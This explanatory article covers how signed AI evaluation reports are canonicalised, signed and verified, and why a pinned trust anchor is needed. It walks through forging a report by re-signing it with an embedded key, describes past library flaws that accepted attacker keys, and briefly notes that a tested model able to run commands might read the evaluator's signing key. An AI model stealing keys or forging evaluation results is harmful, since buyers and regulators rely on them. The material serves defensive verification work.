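# Integrity and attribution in signed AI evaluation reports, and why verification needs a pinned trust anchor

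## What is a signed AI evaluation report, and who relies on the signature?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves by giving it questions or tasks and analysing its responses. An evaluation report is a file that records the model tested, the test used, and the result. A signed report also contains a signature, a short value that the signer computed from the rest of the file with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature, and the check fails if the content has changed since the signing. A passed check does not by itself identify the signer.

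### What the report holds and who acts on it

A report needs to describe the evaluation as well as give the score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format for publishing evaluation results, has fields for who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the generation settings, how they computed each metric and, where available, the model's individual outputs. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, adds the test's purpose and the kind of use it represents.

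An evaluation from December 2026 shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the test settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Deleting those facts from the report would make the result look more alarming without changing any of the numbers. In response to the report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

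Buyers and regulators also read evaluation reports. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects businesses and governments to need evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. In Europe, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes safety reports that document external evaluations, and a duty to keep detailed records for at least ten years, so an official may want to check a signature long after the evaluator made it.

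Some readers of these reports are programs. Software companies automatically build and test each change to their products in a continuous integration pipeline. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes organisations running thousands of AI tests in such pipelines without human review. A release gate is a pipeline step that reads the score from a report and lets the new version through if the score is high enough. If nobody looks at the file, only the gate's own checks can catch a forged score.

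Few of these readers could catch a false number by repeating the test. One reason, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Comparing reports does not help much either, because there is usually no second figure to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their figures diverged beyond a 5% threshold in about half the cases, so a mismatch between two labs is weak evidence of tampering.

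### An invented example: Harbor Lab and Model M

In this invented example, Harbor Lab, an independent evaluator, sends 1,000 harmful requests to Model M. The model refuses 930 of them. Harbor Lab writes a report giving the refusal rate as 93.0%, but someone wants the report to give 99.0% instead.

Real evaluators publish figures like these. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The six-point difference matters if a buyer's threshold lies between 93% and 99%, because the buyer would then use the altered report to buy a model that the true one would have ruled out.

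### Digests and canonical bytes

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one byte gives a digest that looks unrelated. No publicly known method finds two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so two people can check whether their copies of a long report are identical by comparing 64 characters.

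Computing a digest takes no key. Someone who changes 93.0% to 99.0% in the report can compute the digest of the altered file as easily as Harbor Lab computed the digest of the original. A digest sent with the report therefore catches accidental damage but does not stop a forger, who can replace both.

There is also a practical difficulty, which is that a hash function works on bytes and takes no account of meaning. Evaluation reports are often in JSON, a text format that lets software write the same content in many ways. Here are two versions of Harbor Lab's result:

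```
{"model": "Model M", "prompts": 1000, "refused": 930, "refusal_rate": 93.0}

{"refusal_rate":93,"refused":930,"prompts":1000,"model":"Model M"}
```

A program that reads either file gets the same four facts, but the two files have different digests because their bytes differ. The version with spaces is 75 bytes long and the compact version is 66, the fields come in a different order, and 93.0 has become 93. This can happen without tampering, for example when someone opens a report in one tool and saves it from another. If Harbor Lab signed the spaced version and the buyer's software checked the compact one, the check would fail on a genuine report.

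The remedy is to agree on one byte sequence for each report, its canonical bytes, and to compute digests and signatures only over those. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out rules that many systems follow. Software removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the field names, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the text as UTF-8. The order of items in a list stays as it was, because there the order may carry meaning. Both of Harbor Lab's files then lead to the same 66 bytes:

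```
{"model":"Model M","prompts":1000,"refusal_rate":93,"refused":930}
```

A forger has to change two bytes, the 3 in 93 and the 3 in 930, to turn this into a consistent report of 99.0%.

Some files have no canonical form, and the software has to reject them. Suppose a report contains the field "refused" twice, once with 930 and once with 990. Some programs keep one value and some the other, so the buyer's signature checker and release gate could read different numbers from the same file. JCS forbids repeated names partly for this reason. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) forbids them too. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, and it specifies signed receipts for single decisions by AI systems. A receipt is smaller than an evaluation report, but the mechanics are the same.

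The signer and verifier also have to follow exactly the same rules. Chueayen's format treats numbers slightly differently from JCS, and common software differs in how it writes values below 0.0001, so the draft requires the issuer to round such values before signing. This problem could affect an evaluation report with very small error rates.

A signer can avoid canonical forms by wrapping the exact bytes of the report in an envelope and signing those bytes. Akka's *Signed evidence*, the documentation for a product that signs records of adversarial tests, describes this approach. If the envelope encodes its contents, the report is no longer readable as ordinary JSON. Rundgren and colleagues designed JCS so that a JSON file could be signed and remain JSON.

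### The three signature operations

A digital signature scheme consists of three operations:

```
KeyGen()          gives  (sk, pk)
Sign(sk, m)       gives  s
Verify(pk, m, s)  gives  true or false
```

KeyGen produces a pair of keys: a private key sk, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key pk, which anyone may have. Sign takes the private key and a message m, here the canonical bytes of the report, and produces the signature s. Verify takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns true if the signature is valid for that message and key. In Ed25519, the scheme in Chueayen's draft, a public key is 32 bytes long and a signature is 64 bytes. Ed25519 hashes the message itself, so the signer can pass it the canonical bytes directly. Other systems compute a digest first and sign that.

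Two properties make the scheme useful. If s came from Sign(sk, m), then Verify(pk, m, s) returns true for the matching pk. And someone who has pk and any number of reports signed with sk, but not sk itself, has no practical way to find a signature that Verify accepts for a new message using publicly known attacks and existing computers. Chueayen points out that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, which matters for records kept for many years.

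Harbor Lab runs KeyGen once, keeps sk secret and publishes pk. After the evaluation, it puts the report into canonical form, runs Sign on the resulting bytes and adds the signature s to the file as an extra field. The buyer's software reads the file, removes the signature field because a signature cannot cover itself, puts the rest into canonical form and runs Verify with Harbor Lab's public key. Verify returns true for the original report and false for a copy with the two altered bytes, in which case Rundgren and colleagues require the software to abort.

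*AEX* (2026) and *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describe designs for signing what AI systems produce, and both use the same combination of sorted JSON and Ed25519. Parties who already share a secret key can instead use a message authentication code (MAC), which they create and check with that same key.

Anyone can run KeyGen as often as they like. It takes no name as input, and the 32-byte public key it produces contains nothing that identifies a person or an organisation.

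### Who might forge the report

The developer of Model M has the most obvious motive and may well have an early copy. SecureBio, for instance, shares its reports with developers before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but its rules don't allow them to redact unfavourable findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that developers also often mention evaluation results in the document they release with a new model, sometimes with little detail on how the evaluators reached them.

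The developer can change 93.0% to 99.0% in its copy, or write a whole report in Harbor Lab's name. It can also remove Harbor Lab's signature and sign the altered file with its own key, which is called re-signing. But without Harbor Lab's private key, it cannot make a signature on the altered bytes that Verify accepts under Harbor Lab's public key. Even edits that everyone has agreed on, such as redactions, change the bytes, so Harbor Lab has to sign the edited version itself. A signature also doesn't stop a developer from submitting a different model for testing than the one it sells, because that deception happens before there is a report to sign.

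Anyone who handles the file on its way to the buyer, such as a hosting site, a reseller or an earlier step in the buyer's own pipeline, can edit and re-sign the report as the developer can, but also lacks the private key. Even without forging anything, these handlers can withhold the report or deliver an old one. If Harbor Lab once measured 99.0% on an earlier version of Model M, its report on that version still passes Verify because Harbor Lab signed it. The buyer has to notice that the version or the date is wrong. The design in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* makes this easier by putting an expiry time and a random one-time number into each signed record, so that a verifier that stores past records can reject one it has already accepted.

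Software running beside the evaluation is the most dangerous possible forger if it can read the signing key. Suppose Harbor Lab keeps sk in a file on the machine that runs the tests. A compromised code library or another job on the same server might be able to open the file, and so might the tested model if the test lets it run commands. The UK institute's evaluation involved a similar task, recovering an administrator's password hash from a protected network.

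A program that has read sk can run Sign on the bytes that give 99.0%, and Verify will return true under Harbor Lab's real public key. Nothing in the file would reveal the forgery. If the program can also send the key elsewhere, the program's owner can keep signing reports after the evaluation has ended. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same weakness in proposals for AI chips that sign statements of their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake that chip's location. In Akka's product, the signing key is the one the customer's build attaches to its software releases, so a thief could presumably sign false releases as well as false test records.

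A thief who steals Harbor Lab's signing key cannot use it to sign for a different lab or to change copies of the true report that Harbor Lab or its readers have already stored. If someone compares one of those copies with the forgery, they will find two validly signed reports on the same test with different results, which Harbor Lab will have to explain.

### Integrity and attribution

A report has integrity if it has not changed since someone signed it. A verifier, the person or program that checks a report before relying on it, tests integrity by running Verify on the report's canonical bytes.

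Attribution means that a verifier can trace a report to an identified signer. It requires a valid signature and a reason to believe that the public key used to check the signature belongs to Harbor Lab.

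## What does a valid signature show when the report supplies its own public key?

The buyer needs a public key to run Verify, and the easiest place to find one is the report itself. Several formats for signed files have a field for the key. Chueayen's receipts for AI decisions, for example, carry the issuer's public key next to the signature. An embedded key is a public key included in the report whose signature it checks.

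If the buyer's software takes the key from that field and consults nothing else, a valid signature shows only that somebody made a key pair and signed the file with it. The signer could be Harbor Lab or anyone else who has handled the file.

### Re-signing Harbor Lab's report

Suppose that Harbor Lab's report format has two more fields, one for the signer's name and one for the public key. Writing pk_H for Harbor Lab's public key, the canonical bytes of the true report are:

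```
{"model":"Model M","prompts":1000,"public_key":"pk_H","refusal_rate":93,"refused":930,"signer":"Harbor Lab"}
```

Harbor Lab signs these bytes with its private key sk_H and adds the signature to the file. The buyer's software reads pk_H from the file, runs Verify and gets true.

The developer of Model M, who wants the report to give 99.0%, now does the following:

1. Delete Harbor Lab's signature from the file.
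2. Change 930 to 990, and 93 to 99.
3. Run KeyGen to get a new key pair, sk_F and pk_F.
4. Put pk_F in the public key field in place of pk_H, and leave the name "Harbor Lab" where it is.
5. Put the file into canonical form, run Sign on the bytes with sk_F, and add the resulting signature s_F to the file.

The canonical bytes, which we can call m_F, are now:

```
{"model":"Model M","prompts":1000,"public_key":"pk_F","refusal_rate":99,"refused":990,"signer":"Harbor Lab"}
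```

The buyer's software again reads the key from the file and runs Verify. The outcome depends entirely on which key it uses:

```
Verify(pk_F, m_F, s_F) = true     with the key in the file
Verify(pk_H, m_F, s_F) = false    with Harbor Lab's real key
```

The developer needed no secret from Harbor Lab, and the computation takes a fraction of a second. The re-signed report always passes verification, because any signature scheme has to accept a signature made properly with the matching private key. A longer key or a quantum-resistant scheme would not prevent this. Including the public key field in the signed data doesn't help either, because the developer signs the new key along with everything else. The words "Harbor Lab" are ordinary text in the file, and Verify does not compare them with anything.

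The developer could even have skipped the first two steps. Someone who has never seen a report from Harbor Lab can write one from scratch, generate a key and sign it, and the same software will accept it.

### Changing only the signer

A forger may also leave the result alone and change who appears to have produced it. Suppose a second evaluator, Quill Testing, has never tested Model M. It takes Harbor Lab's true report, replaces the name and public key with its own, and signs the file. The report still gives the correct refusal rate of 93.0%, and Verify returns true.

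This can mislead a buyer even though every number is correct. A buyer who receives both files will think that two laboratories tested the model independently and got the same result. Published results are rarely accompanied by a second test, so a matching result would be persuasive. A developer could use the same trick to pass off an in-house test as an outside laboratory's work.

Quill Testing made a new signature, but with some signature schemes a forger can reuse the original. In *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols (extended version)*, Chevalier and Kourjieh (2007) study schemes in which an intruder who has a public key and a signed message can compute a new key pair that matches the existing signature. The intruder can then claim to have issued the message. The paper also covers a version of the attack in which the intruder finds both a new key pair and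 a different message that match the existing signature.

Cryptographers have defined extra properties that rule out such attacks. One is exclusive ownership, which protects against someone taking over a message and its signature under a new public key (Fischlin, Mitrokotsa and Tomy, 2025, *BUFFing Threshold Signature Schemes*). Another is non re-signability, which protects against an attacker who sees a signature but does not know the message, and wants to sign that same message with another key. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2020) first formally defined this property in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*. They report that the lack of such properties has led to attacks on real protocols.

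None of this protects Harbor Lab's report. The forger can read the whole message and doesn't need the old signature, so they sign the file as any honest user would. No signature scheme could prevent this without also preventing honest users from signing files.

### The unforgeability game

Re-signing does not break the signature scheme, because the standard definition of a secure scheme covers a different situation. The definition goes back to *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). At the time, people often called signature schemes secure without specifying the attack they meant, and the paper classifies both the attacks and the ways a scheme can fail.

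An enemy who attacks the signatures of a particular user, A, can succeed to different degrees. In the worst case, the enemy computes A's private key. Less seriously, the enemy might find another efficient way to sign any message as A, or forge A's signature on one message chosen in advance. The least serious failure is existential forgery, in which the enemy forges A's signature on at least one message but has no control over which, so the message may be nonsense. A scheme that prevents existential forgery also prevents the other failures.

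In an adaptive chosen-message attack, the enemy can ask A to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. Goldwasser and colleagues compare A's position to that of a notary public, who has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. An evaluator is in a similar position if developers can influence the text of its reports.

Cryptographers now usually state the definition as a game between an attacker and an honest challenger, who plays the part of A:

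```
1. The challenger runs KeyGen() to get (sk, pk)
   and gives pk to the attacker.
2. The attacker chooses messages m1, m2, ..., mq one at a time
   and receives Sign(sk, mi) for each before choosing the next.
3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a signature s*.
4. The attacker wins if Verify(pk, m*, s*) = true
   and m* is not one of m1, ..., mq.
```

The last condition is needed because showing a signature that A really made is not forgery. A scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA secure, if no attacker with feasible computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means that as the keys get longer, the chance falls faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length.

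The challenger honestly creates the key pair in step 1, before the attacker does anything, and uses the same public key, pk_H, in step 4. A developer who submits the re-signed report therefore loses this game, because the challenger checks m_F and s_F with pk_H and gets false.

The buyer's software was playing another game, in which the attacker supplies the key as well:

```
The attacker outputs a message m*, a signature s* and a key pk*.
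The attacker wins if Verify(pk*, m*, s*) = true.
```

When a report supplies its own public key, anyone can produce one that passes verification by running KeyGen to create a key pair and then Sign with the private key. A proof that the signature scheme is EUF-CMA secure does not protect a buyer against this, because it only covers forgeries under a key that an honest party generated and that the verifier uses.

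Careful designs treat the security of the signature scheme and the authenticity of the keys as separate matters. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) describes a protocol in which two parties sign the same document with keys held in secure hardware. It assumes that the signature scheme is EUF-CMA secure. It separately assumes that the verifier already holds the hardware manufacturers' genuine root keys and got them out of band, through a channel that the document's supplier does not control. One of the adversaries it considers forges no signature but tries to pass off an ordinary software key as a key held in hardware.

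### What the embedded-key check catches and misses

An embedded-key check is still useful against accidents. Verify returns false if a disk fault changes a byte or a download stops halfway. It also returns false if someone edits the result but leaves the old key and signature in place, perhaps because they do not know the file is signed or have no tool for making a new signature.

| What happened to the file | Check with the key in the file | Check with Harbor Lab's key, obtained beforehand |
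|---|---|---|
| A fault changed some bytes | Fails | Fails |
| Someone changed 930 to 990 and left the key and signature alone | Fails | Fails |
| Someone changed 930 to 990, replaced the key and signed again | Passes | Fails |
| Someone changed only the signer's name and key, and signed again | Passes | Fails |
| Someone invented a whole report in Harbor Lab's name | Passes | Fails |

An embedded-key signature protects against a deliberate forger about as well as a digest stored in the file, though it looks much more reassuring to a buyer. Making a new key and signature is hardly more work than computing a new digest.

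There is one more weakness, which arises because the forger can choose a public key that KeyGen would never produce. An Ed25519 signature consists of two parts, R and S, and the verifier checks an equation between points on an elliptic curve:

```
S·B = R + h·A
```

Here B is a fixed point that all users share, A is the signer's public key, and h is a number computed by hashing R, A and the message. The message enters the equation only through h. One point on the curve behaves like zero when added to others. If the forger uses that point as the public key A, then h·A is also zero, whatever the message, and the equation becomes S·B = R. The forger can choose any S, compute R from it, and get a signature that is valid for every report carrying that key. Some software libraries reject such keys, but others accept them. With those that do, anyone could edit the report after the forger had signed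 it, and an embedded-key check would still pass.

Chueayen's draft warns that checking a receipt only against its embedded key proves the integrity of the object but not the identity of the issuer. That is right for accidental damage, but it can make a buyer too confident that nobody changed the report deliberately. The developer re-signed the report after changing it, so the check correctly shows no change since that signature. The buyer wants to know whether the report has changed since Harbor Lab signed it, which an embedded key cannot show. Proving integrity against a deliberate forger therefore requires something from outside the report, just as attribution does. The draft requires the verifier to compare the embedded key with one that it obtained out of band.

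Programmers can easily leave that comparison out, since it is often a separate step. pkg.go.dev's *attest* (2026) documents a small package for signing compliance evidence. Its Verify function checks a signature with the public key embedded in that signature. Another function, Fingerprint, returns a short digest of the public key so that someone can compare it with a fingerprint they trust. A program that calls both and makes the comparison can attribute the evidence to a signer, but one that calls only Verify will accept evidence re-signed with anyone's key.

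### Two libraries that accepted the attacker's key

Widely used software has had this flaw. JSON Web Signature (JWS) is a standard format for signed data, and websites use it for login tokens, which are signed records of who a user is. The standard allows a signer to put a public key in the header of the signed data. Cisco's open-source library node-jose used the key from that header to check the signature.

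OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-0114* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes an attack with the same steps as the forgery of Harbor Lab's report. The attacker removes the original signature, adds a new public key to the header and signs with the matching private key. The entry attributes the flaw to node-jose following the JWS standard. This slightly overstates the standard's role, since an application can carry a key in the header and still check whether the key belongs to a trusted party. OSV's *CVE-2018-0114* (2018) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, and the attack requires neither an account nor any action by a user.

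According to the change log in Socket's *node-jose*, a signature that matched an embedded key used to pass by default. Since the fix in version 0.11.0, released on 30 November 2017, it fails unless developers set the `allowEmbeddedKeys` option to true. The option is still dangerous for anyone who sets it without checking the key in some other way.

A worse case came six years later in xml-crypto, a library that signs and checks documents in XML, another text format for data. A signed XML document can include a KeyInfo element, which may contain a certificate, a file that holds a public key and the name of its supposed owner. OSV's *GHSA-2xp3-57p7-qf4v* (2024) reports that versions from 4.0.0 up to but not including 6.0.0 accepted any certificate they found there. An attacker could therefore change the document, sign it with a new private key and attach a certificate for that key. The flaw,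 also known as CVE-2024-32962, has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. This is above the node-jose flaw's score because the raters judged that the xml-crypto flaw could also expose confidential data and harm systems beyond the library itself.

What makes this case worse is that a careful application was vulnerable too. A programmer could configure xml-crypto with a specific certificate, in a setting called `publicCert`, and reasonably expect the library to use it. The library chose its key with this line of code:

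```
const key = this.getCertFromKeyInfo(this.keyInfo) || this.publicCert || this.privateKey;
```

In JavaScript, the `||` operator takes the value on its left unless that value is empty. The library therefore used the certificate in the document, and used the configured one only if the document had none. If an attacker added a certificate to the document, the library would not use the one the programmer had configured, which was the outside information that an embedded-key check lacks.

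The maintainers needed two attempts to fix this. *Remove the default for getKeyInfoContent forcing a consumer to choose* (cjbarth, 2023) switched off the default for a similarly named function that has no effect on how the library checks signatures. Two months later, the user srd90 pointed out that re-signed documents still passed. *Set getCertFromKeyInfo to noop* (cjbarth, 2024) switched off the right function, so by default the library no longer reads a certificate from the document and uses the configured one instead. The maintainers merged this second change on 26 January 2024, and it became part of version 6.0.0.

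Srd90 had also suggested reversing the order of preference in the line of code above. Socket's comparison of versions 5.1.1 and 6.0.0 shows a change to the defaults but not to that order. An application that switches `getCertFromKeyInfo` back on will therefore again use the document's certificate in preference to its own, and has to check it against a list of trusted certificates. According to OSV, people who cannot upgrade can work around the problem by making the same check or by switching the function off by hand.

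In the discussion of the second fix, srd90 argued that people upgrading to version 4 or 5 were quite likely to disable signature checking by accident. He cited a proposed upgrade in node-saml, a single sign-on library, that was about to do this. He also asked for a public vulnerability notice to alert those who had already upgraded. The notice appeared on 1 May 2024, more than three months after the fix.

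Ordinary tests would not have revealed either flaw, because both libraries would have accepted a genuine document and rejected one with a changed byte. A test for these flaws needs a document that someone has altered and then signed again with a new key. Anyone who writes software to check evaluation reports can make such a file in a few lines of code and confirm that the software rejects it.

### Integrity from a known digest

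Integrity without attribution is possible, even against a deliberate forger, but an embedded key does not provide it. Lecture notes from the Technical University of Munich suggest sending a message's digest through a separate channel that the recipient trusts, such as a phone call or a letter. An attacker can then still replace the message, but not the digest.

Suppose an anonymous user posts an unsigned report on Model M in an online forum. A buyer saves the file on a shared server and copies its SHA-256 digest into a paper notebook. Six months later, the buyer computes the file's digest again and it matches the one in the notebook, so the file is unchanged. This holds even if a forger had full control of the server, because the forger could not reach the notebook and would have needed to find a different file with the same digest.

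The buyer still doesn't know who wrote the report. The anonymous user may have run the test, copied someone else's result or made up the number. If Harbor Lab had read the digest to the buyer over the phone, the buyer would also know that Harbor Lab vouched for the file. But the buyer would know this from recognising the caller, since the digest would be the same in either case.

This example bears on an old question in cryptography, whether integrity can be separated from attribution. Textbooks usually call attribution "data origin authentication" and hold that the two cannot be fully separated, for two reasons. First, whoever alters data effectively becomes its new source, so the report giving 99.0% is the developer's work, whatever name it carries. Second, if nobody can determine where data came from, there is no original to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether it has changed.

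*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines data integrity and data origin authentication separately. Data integrity means that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost in an unauthorised or accidental manner. The definition expressly excludes whether the source of the data is trustworthy. Data origin authentication means corroborating that the source is the one claimed, which Shirey says is impossible if the data has been altered.

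The notebook example supports Shirey's one-way dependence. A buyer who cannot tell whether someone has changed the 93.0 cannot attribute that figure to Harbor Lab, so attribution needs integrity. But the buyer with the notebook can establish the figure's integrity without being able to attribute it, which contradicts the stronger claim that neither can exist without the other.

For someone deciding whether to rely on an evaluation, the source that matters is whoever ran the test. A defender of the stronger claim could reply that the buyer is the source in the notebook example. Under a common textbook definition, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority since an authorised source created, transmitted or stored it, and the buyer stored this file. That reply works, but only if "source" means whoever established the reference copy.

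Cryptographers knew of exceptions early on. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, a 1987 conference paper, Simmons wrote that the theory normally treats the two aims "as though they are inseparable", and he did the same in his own analysis. But he noted recent work that achieved message integrity while keeping the source anonymous, and other work that verified someone's identity without conveying any further information. He concluded that the two aims can be separated in some instances, and left open whether his classification needed another dimension as a result.

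The textbook argument is right that a verifier needs something to compare the report with. It must be something the forger could not replace, but it need not be the author's identity. The digest in the notebook meets that condition for only one file, so the buyer would need another trusted digest for every new report. If the buyer instead gets Harbor Lab's public key once, through a channel the forger does not control, the buyer can use it to check every report Harbor Lab signs with that key, including future ones.

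## What is a trust anchor, and how does a pinned public key provide one?

A trust anchor is a key or other fact that a verifier accepts beforehand and does not derive from the report. The simplest kind is a pinned key, a public key that the verifier's own configuration lists as the one to accept for a named signer. If the buyer gets pk_H directly from Harbor Lab and pins it, the re-signed report of 99.0% fails verification because the developer of Model M does not have the matching private key.

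### Definitions in the internet standards

The term "trust anchor" comes from certificate systems, in which an organisation called a certification authority signs certificates to vouch for the keys in them. A second authority may certify the first one's key, and a third may certify the second's, but the chain has to start somewhere. Shirey defines a trust anchor as the established point of trust from which someone begins to check such a chain. This point of trust is usually based on the authority of a person, an office or an organisation.

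Shirey adds that some authors use "trust anchor" to mean a bare public key, while others mean an authority or its certificate. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the internet standard for checking certificates, says that the verifier needs the authority's name, the signature algorithm, the public key and any parameters that the algorithm requires.

A verifier may receive this information as a self-signed certificate, which contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature is no reason to trust the certificate, because anyone can make one, just as anyone can sign a report that carries its own key. According to Cooper, the verifier trusts the information because it arrived by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure". The standard treats the choice of anchor as a matter of policy, so the person who runs the verifier has to choose the anchor.

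*Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor as an authoritative entity, represented by a public key and by data that limit what the entity is authoritative for. By this definition, Harbor Lab is the anchor and pk_H represents it. *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (Abley, 2025) finds that in all these uses, the decision to trust the anchor comes from outside the system that relies on it.

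### The "speaks for" inference

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic that shows exactly what the anchor contributes. It deals with principals, which can be people, organisations, machines or keys. "K says s" means that the verifier has a valid signature on the statement s under the public key K. "K speaks for A" means that if K says something, the verifier may conclude that A says it too. Together they give this inference:

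```
K says s
K speaks for A
--------------
A says s
```

When the buyer runs Verify on Harbor Lab's true report with pk_H, the result shows that the statement "Model M refused 93.0%" was signed with the private key matching pk_H. The buyer also needs to know that pk_H belongs to Harbor Lab, which no signature check on the report can establish. The buyer knows this because they pinned pk_H under Harbor Lab's name.

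The forged report contains the name "Harbor Lab" next to the developer's key, pk_F. In the logic, this amounts to pk_F saying that pk_F speaks for Harbor Lab. Lampson and colleagues do let a principal appoint others to speak for it, by a rule they call handoff. But the appointment has to come from that principal or from someone who already speaks for it. The key pk_F can therefore appoint other keys to speak for pk_F. It could appoint a key to speak for Harbor Lab only if it already spoke for Harbor Lab, which is what the buyer is trying to find out. The most that the buyer can conclude is:

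```
pk_F says (Harbor Lab says "Model M refused 99.0%")
```

Lampson and colleagues treat this as quotation, and point out that whoever quotes someone may be mistaken or lying.

Certificates rely on the handoff rule. Suppose the buyer already knows a certification authority's public key and trusts the authority to speak for Harbor Lab. If the authority signs a certificate stating that pk_H speaks for Harbor Lab, the buyer can conclude that it does. The buyer can get the certificate from any database, even an untrustworthy one, because the buyer checks the authority's signature on it. The buyer still has to pin the authority's key in place of pk_H.

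The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends the same reasoning for AI models. In its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a claim about a test result has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P might be a benchmark score. Consumers first decide whether they trust A, and then check the signature. A valid signature shows that A claimed P, but whether P is true depends on how well A ran the test.

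### The verification algorithm in the receipts draft

Chueayen's Internet-Draft of August 2026 sets out the whole check for its AI receipts. It is an individual draft that expires in February 2027. It covers inference decisions, such as whether a system allowed or blocked a request to a language model, and it expressly does not define methods for evaluating models. The order of its checks would suit an evaluation report all the same. A verifier that already holds a trusted public key for the issuer does the following:

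1. Check that all required fields are present and have the right form. The public key and the signature, for example, must have the right lengths.
2. Check that there are no unknown fields at the top level.
3. Check that any optional fields follow the rules.
4. Check that the outcome is one of the permitted values, such as ALLOWED or BLOCKED.
5. Check that the embedded public key equals the trusted public key.
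6. Rebuild the canonical bytes.
7. Verify the signature over those bytes, using the trusted public key and the algorithm that the format's version number specifies.

Harbor Lab's report would fail at step 1 because it lacks the fields of a receipt. Suppose Harbor Lab publishes a list of its own fields and the buyer's software uses that list in steps 1 to 4. The forged report passes all four steps, since it has the right fields and 990 refusals out of 1,000 is a plausible result. Step 5 compares pk_F with pk_H and rejects the report because the keys differ.

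The developer could try again by leaving pk_H in the public key field and signing with sk_F. This version passes step 5 but fails step 7, because the signature does not match pk_H:

| Key in the file | Key used to sign | Step 5 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pk_F | sk_F | Fails | Not reached |
| pk_H | sk_F | Passes | Fails |
| pk_H | sk_H | Passes | Passes |

Only someone with Harbor Lab's private key can produce the last row.

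Software that skipped the key comparison in step 5 would still reject both forgeries, as long as it used the trusted key in step 7. The comparison protects against a mistake like the one in xml-crypto, where the software used the document's key instead of the trusted one. After step 5 the two keys are identical, so mixing them up does no harm. The comparison also lets the software report that the file names an unexpected key, which is more helpful than "invalid signature".

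### Keys, fingerprints, roots and Sigstore identities

The draft's anchor is a full public key, which the buyer's software can use directly to check a signature. A verifier can instead store a key fingerprint, which is a digest of the key. The software then computes the digest of the key embedded in the report and compares it with the stored one. If the digests match, it uses the embedded key to check the signature. This is safe because nobody knows how to find another key with the same SHA-256 digest.

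For Ed25519, a fingerprint saves no space, since the key and the digest are both 32 bytes long. Fingerprints are more useful for older schemes such as RSA, whose keys take up hundreds of bytes. People sometimes shorten fingerprints to make them easier to read aloud, but this is dangerous. A fingerprint of eight hexadecimal characters has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a forger with an ordinary computer can generate keys until one matches.

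If the buyer deals with many evaluators, it may prefer to store the key of one certification authority, known as a root, and the name it expects for each signer. Harbor Lab then sends its certificate with the report. The software checks the certificate with the root's key, confirms that it names Harbor Lab, and verifies the report with the key in the certificate.

Sigstore, a signing system for software, uses certificates that expire within minutes. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, describe how such systems work. If Harbor Lab used Sigstore, it would sign a report as follows:

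1. The signing software generates a key pair for this one report.
2. A member of staff logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who controls an account.
3. The provider issues a token confirming the login.
4. Sigstore's certification authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
5. The software signs the report and discards the private key.

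Harbor Lab has no long-term signing key for anyone to steal. The certificate will usually have expired before a buyer reads the report, so the buyer also needs evidence, typically from a public log, that Harbor Lab signed the report while the certificate was valid.

The buyer's anchor is then Sigstore's root plus an expected identity, which is an account, such as reports@harborlab.example, and the provider that confirmed it. The buyer has to check both the account and the provider, because a careless or dishonest provider could confirm that account for somebody else.

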